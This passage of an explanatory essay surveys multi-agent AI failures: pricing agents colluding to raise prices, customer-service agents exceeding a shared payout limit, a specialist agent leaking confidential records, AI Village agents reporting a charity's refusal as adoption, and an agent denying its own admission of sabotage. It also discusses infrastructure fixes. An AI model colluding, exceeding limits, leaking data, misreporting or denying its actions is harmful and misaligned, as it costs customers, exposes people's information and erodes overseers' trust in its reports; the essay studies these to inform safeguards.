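At 20% adoption, 4% of these markets are affected, rising to 16% at 40% adoption and 64% at 80%. If margins rise by 38% in each affected market, the average rise across all of them is about 1.5%, 6% and 24%, respectively. A fourfold increase in adoption therefore increases the harm sixteenfold. These figures assume that stations adopt independently. In practice, whole brands tend to adopt together, but an early estimate of the harm would still be much too low.

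No single event would have alarmed anyone either. In the working paper, prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Changes in the price of crude oil could easily hide a rise of that size.

Although Germany had a record of every price, researchers took about three years to notice the effect and almost seven to publish the final study. The law offered no ready remedy. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities usually look for communication between competitors, so a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no rule in most countries. The public price data that helped the researchers find the problem also lets pricing software monitor competitors perfectly.

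### Pricing agents that run on language models

Language models can also learn to keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and others, who claim to have run the first experiments on this. Their agents reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude.

Adding sellers can weaken collusion between AI agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Agents that aimed for long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level when there were two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four, and 3% with five. Someone who had tested only two and three sellers would have expected prices to keep rising as more were added.

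The number of sellers that is enough to protect customers may depend on the model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets with four sellers, using a cheap model from each of four companies. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Lee measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0% if the sellers compete fully and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly would. When all four sellers used the same model, the average was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. For GPT it was −15%, but customers didn't benefit, because in most runs the price drifted so far above the monopoly level that many of them stopped buying.

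Replacing the model can therefore replace one failure with another. Results for single models were also a poor guide to mixed markets:

| Models in the market | Average of their single-model markets | Result when mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 48% | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 52% | 33% |
| Gemini and GPT | 29% | 35% |
| Claude and GPT | 32% | −4% |
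| GPT and DeepSeek | 4% | −11% |
| All four | 40% | 2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures, so the apparent benefit of using all four models may be due to chance. In single-model markets, however, Claude and Gemini colluded significantly more than DeepSeek and GPT even after correction.

Mixed markets could also mislead an investigator, because the seller that profited most would often be the wrong one to suspect. Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them highest, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and took more of the profit.

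Even knowing which models are in a market isn't enough to predict its prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared different ways of setting up pricing agents. Some agents chose a new price every round after reading the full price history, including competitors' prices. These agents kept prices high when they competed with each other. Others read a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated the probability of charging each price, and their prices moved toward the competitive level. The two designs differed in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But it shows that a company could make its agent more likely to raise prices without changing the model.

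Collusion between language models may also start much faster than it did at the petrol stations. In most of Lee's markets, the runs that settled on a stable price did so within about 30 rounds. If prices changed hourly, 30 rounds would take little more than a day. Real markets have changing costs and customers, which could slow collusion down. A sudden jump in prices would at least be easier to notice than a rise that began a year after adoption.

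### More choices, larger groups and better models

In *Magentic Marketplace* (October 2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market to study what happens when agents represent both customers and businesses. Up to 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, and gained nothing from a purchase that lacked any of them. The benefit of a suitable purchase was its value to the customer minus its price.

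When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44% with its newer GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A newer model didn't guarantee a smaller loss, although the test may understate what GPT-5 can do because it was set to reason as little as possible. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better purchases.

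All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a good offer. This bias does little harm when every available business is suitable. Once many unsuitable ones are added, it hurts customers and gives businesses a reason to compete on speed instead of quality. A tester could have found the bias by giving one customer agent a long list of offers, but might not have foreseen how businesses would exploit it.

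Groups can also develop preferences that their members don't have. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, they paired agents at random and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. The researchers then added agents that always chose the same alternative name. If these agents made up a large enough minority, they could switch the whole group to that name. The share needed varied with the model and the existing convention.

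Moving from one agent to a group introduces a different kind of failure here, since no test of a single agent would reveal the shared bias or the tipping point. The failure seems to stay much the same between small and large groups, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from small trials. But choosing a name is far simpler than negotiating, and nobody loses money if the group picks a bad one.

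The MAST study, by Cemri and others, covers more realistic work, such as writing software. It sorts failures in seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, grouped under poor design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. It compares systems rather than group sizes, so it can't show how failures change as agents are added. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) later had an AI auditor examine 100 of MAST's records. The auditor reported at least one problem in each of the seven systems, and commonly reported that a later agent treated an earlier agent's guess as fact.

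Ma and colleagues also ran their own experiments on five kinds of office work, with ten recent models and 1,158 runs. In one, five customer-service agents could each compensate a customer up to a personal limit, but a lower shared limit applied to the total. They broke the shared limit in 47 of 60 runs. In another, one agent passed a request to a specialist agent that had access to confidential records. In 70 of 90 runs, the specialist's answer gave the person asking information they had no right to see. The specialist could have checked that person's permissions but never did.

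Better models probably fail less often in some of these tasks, but they still fail in the same ways. In four of the five experiments, the main failure occurred with all ten models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra broke the shared limit in two of six runs, while several other models broke it in every run. But Terra leaked confidential information in six of nine runs. With so few runs per model, the exact rates are uncertain.

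Ma and colleagues didn't vary the number of agents, but that number can determine whether a shared limit can be broken. If the shared limit is $40 and each agent may pay a customer $15, two agents can't exceed the limit even if both pay the full amount, but three can, and five could pay out $75. A trial with two agents would find no problem, yet the same software could fail once the company added a third.

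The AI Village has been running longer than any of these experiments. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it grew from four agents to 27 in a little over a year. In one project, the agents offered charities a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, politely declined. The agents recorded its reply as a sign of support and eventually told other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

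In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur in a game, then denied having said so. A second agent produced the timestamped message, but the confident denial still made others doubt their own records. Kozobarich expects better models to hallucinate less and handle context better, but she doubts that this alone will stop groups from treating agreement as evidence or keeping records that nobody reads. Evidence from the Village can't settle the question, because its agents grew in number and capability while their tasks also changed.

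### Fixes that outlast a model

Some fixes, such as training or instructions, change how a model behaves. Such a fix reaches every copy of the model and works even when the agent deals with strangers, but it may disappear when the developer releases a new model or a customer switches to another company's. For example, OpenAI uses exercises to teach models to ignore unauthorised instructions, and each new model needs to be trained this way and tested again.

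Other fixes are part of the infrastructure around the model, such as identity checks, logs, spending limits and automatic halts. Ma and colleagues repaired their office simulations this way, without changing the models. To stop the leaks of confidential information, for instance, they made each request carry the permissions of the person who first asked, so the specialist could release only what that person was allowed to see. After similar repairs to all five simulations, the original failure occurred in three of 100 new runs. They tested the repairs with only one model, so they haven't shown that the repairs work with others. But a payment system that rejects anything above the shared limit should work whichever model makes the request.

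Lee describes similar evidence about collusion from an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others, which used models from three companies in markets with two sellers. Instructions that prohibited collusion didn't reduce it, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

A marketplace could also reduce the advantage of replying first by collecting offers for a minute and then showing them all together in random order. This would work with any model that favours the first offer, but it wouldn't help customers who deal with businesses directly.

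Such fixes can still stop working as agents become more numerous. A $15 limit per agent, built into the infrastructure, no longer protects a $40 total once there are three agents, because their limits add up to $45. A limit on the total avoids this problem, but somebody has to own the account it applies to. The company owns the account in the case of the compensation cap, but there may be no such account across several companies. The stock market's circuit breakers outlasted many generations of trading software but didn't suit the crash of 2010.

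A rule against collusion between pricing agents is also harder to write than a spending limit, because a high price may reflect high costs, and customers normally want sellers to match competitors' price cuts. One option is to give agents less information about competitors. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments with two sellers, prices were 7% above the competitive level when one seller had less data than the other, compared with 22% when both had the same data. But restricting Germany's petrol price data would also make it harder for drivers to compare stations.

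### Learning from simulation before deployment

Simulations had given some warning of what happened at the German petrol stations. In 2008, nine years before the pricing software became widely available there, Waltman and Kaymak reported that simple learning programs could restrict supply almost as much as a monopoly would. In later simulations by Calvano and others, programs learned to punish price cuts and then return to high prices, though the learning could take a long time. The German data is consistent with both the punishment and the slow learning.

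This success is less impressive than it looks, because other simulations suggested the opposite. Some researchers found that collusion depended on how a program learned, or argued that it appeared only because the programs hadn't explored enough alternatives. In 2023 Clark and Ershov wrote that theorists still disagreed about whether pricing algorithms would collude. The simulations had identified a real danger, but researchers couldn't tell from them whether it would occur at actual petrol stations.

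Every simulation also leaves out much of the real market. The sellers in Lee's simulation face constant costs and no new competitors, while the customers in Microsoft's have invented needs and can't complain or return with a better idea of what they want. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that even small decisions about what an agent reads and how often it acts can change the outcome. Even thorough testing of a model may therefore give the wrong result if the simulation omits such details.

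Researchers also have to choose what to simulate, and a scenario can only include what somebody thought of. The smart-grid scenarios by Darius and colleagues also covered collusion between agents that trade energy. The AI Village is useful partly because nobody planned its failures. Simulations can sometimes reveal unexpected problems too. After repairing their five problems, Ma and colleagues had the auditor look for others, and it reported 30 more, two of them unconfirmed.

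The number of combinations limits simulation too. Four models can fill four places in a market in 35 ways if the order doesn't matter. Lee tested 11 of them, which took 176,000 requests to the models. Testing all 35 at the same scale would take 560,000.

Still, researchers can simulate a market in which every participant is an agent before a real one exists. This would have been particularly useful in Germany, where trials at single stations couldn't reveal the effect. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and flag programs that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high. Lee's results suggest that the authorities should test each program against competitors' software as well as against copies of itself. The authorities would first need to know which programs compete in the same markets. Clark and Ershov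 recommend a census of the pricing software at petrol stations, because even in Germany, where every price is recorded, nobody had a list of the software in use.
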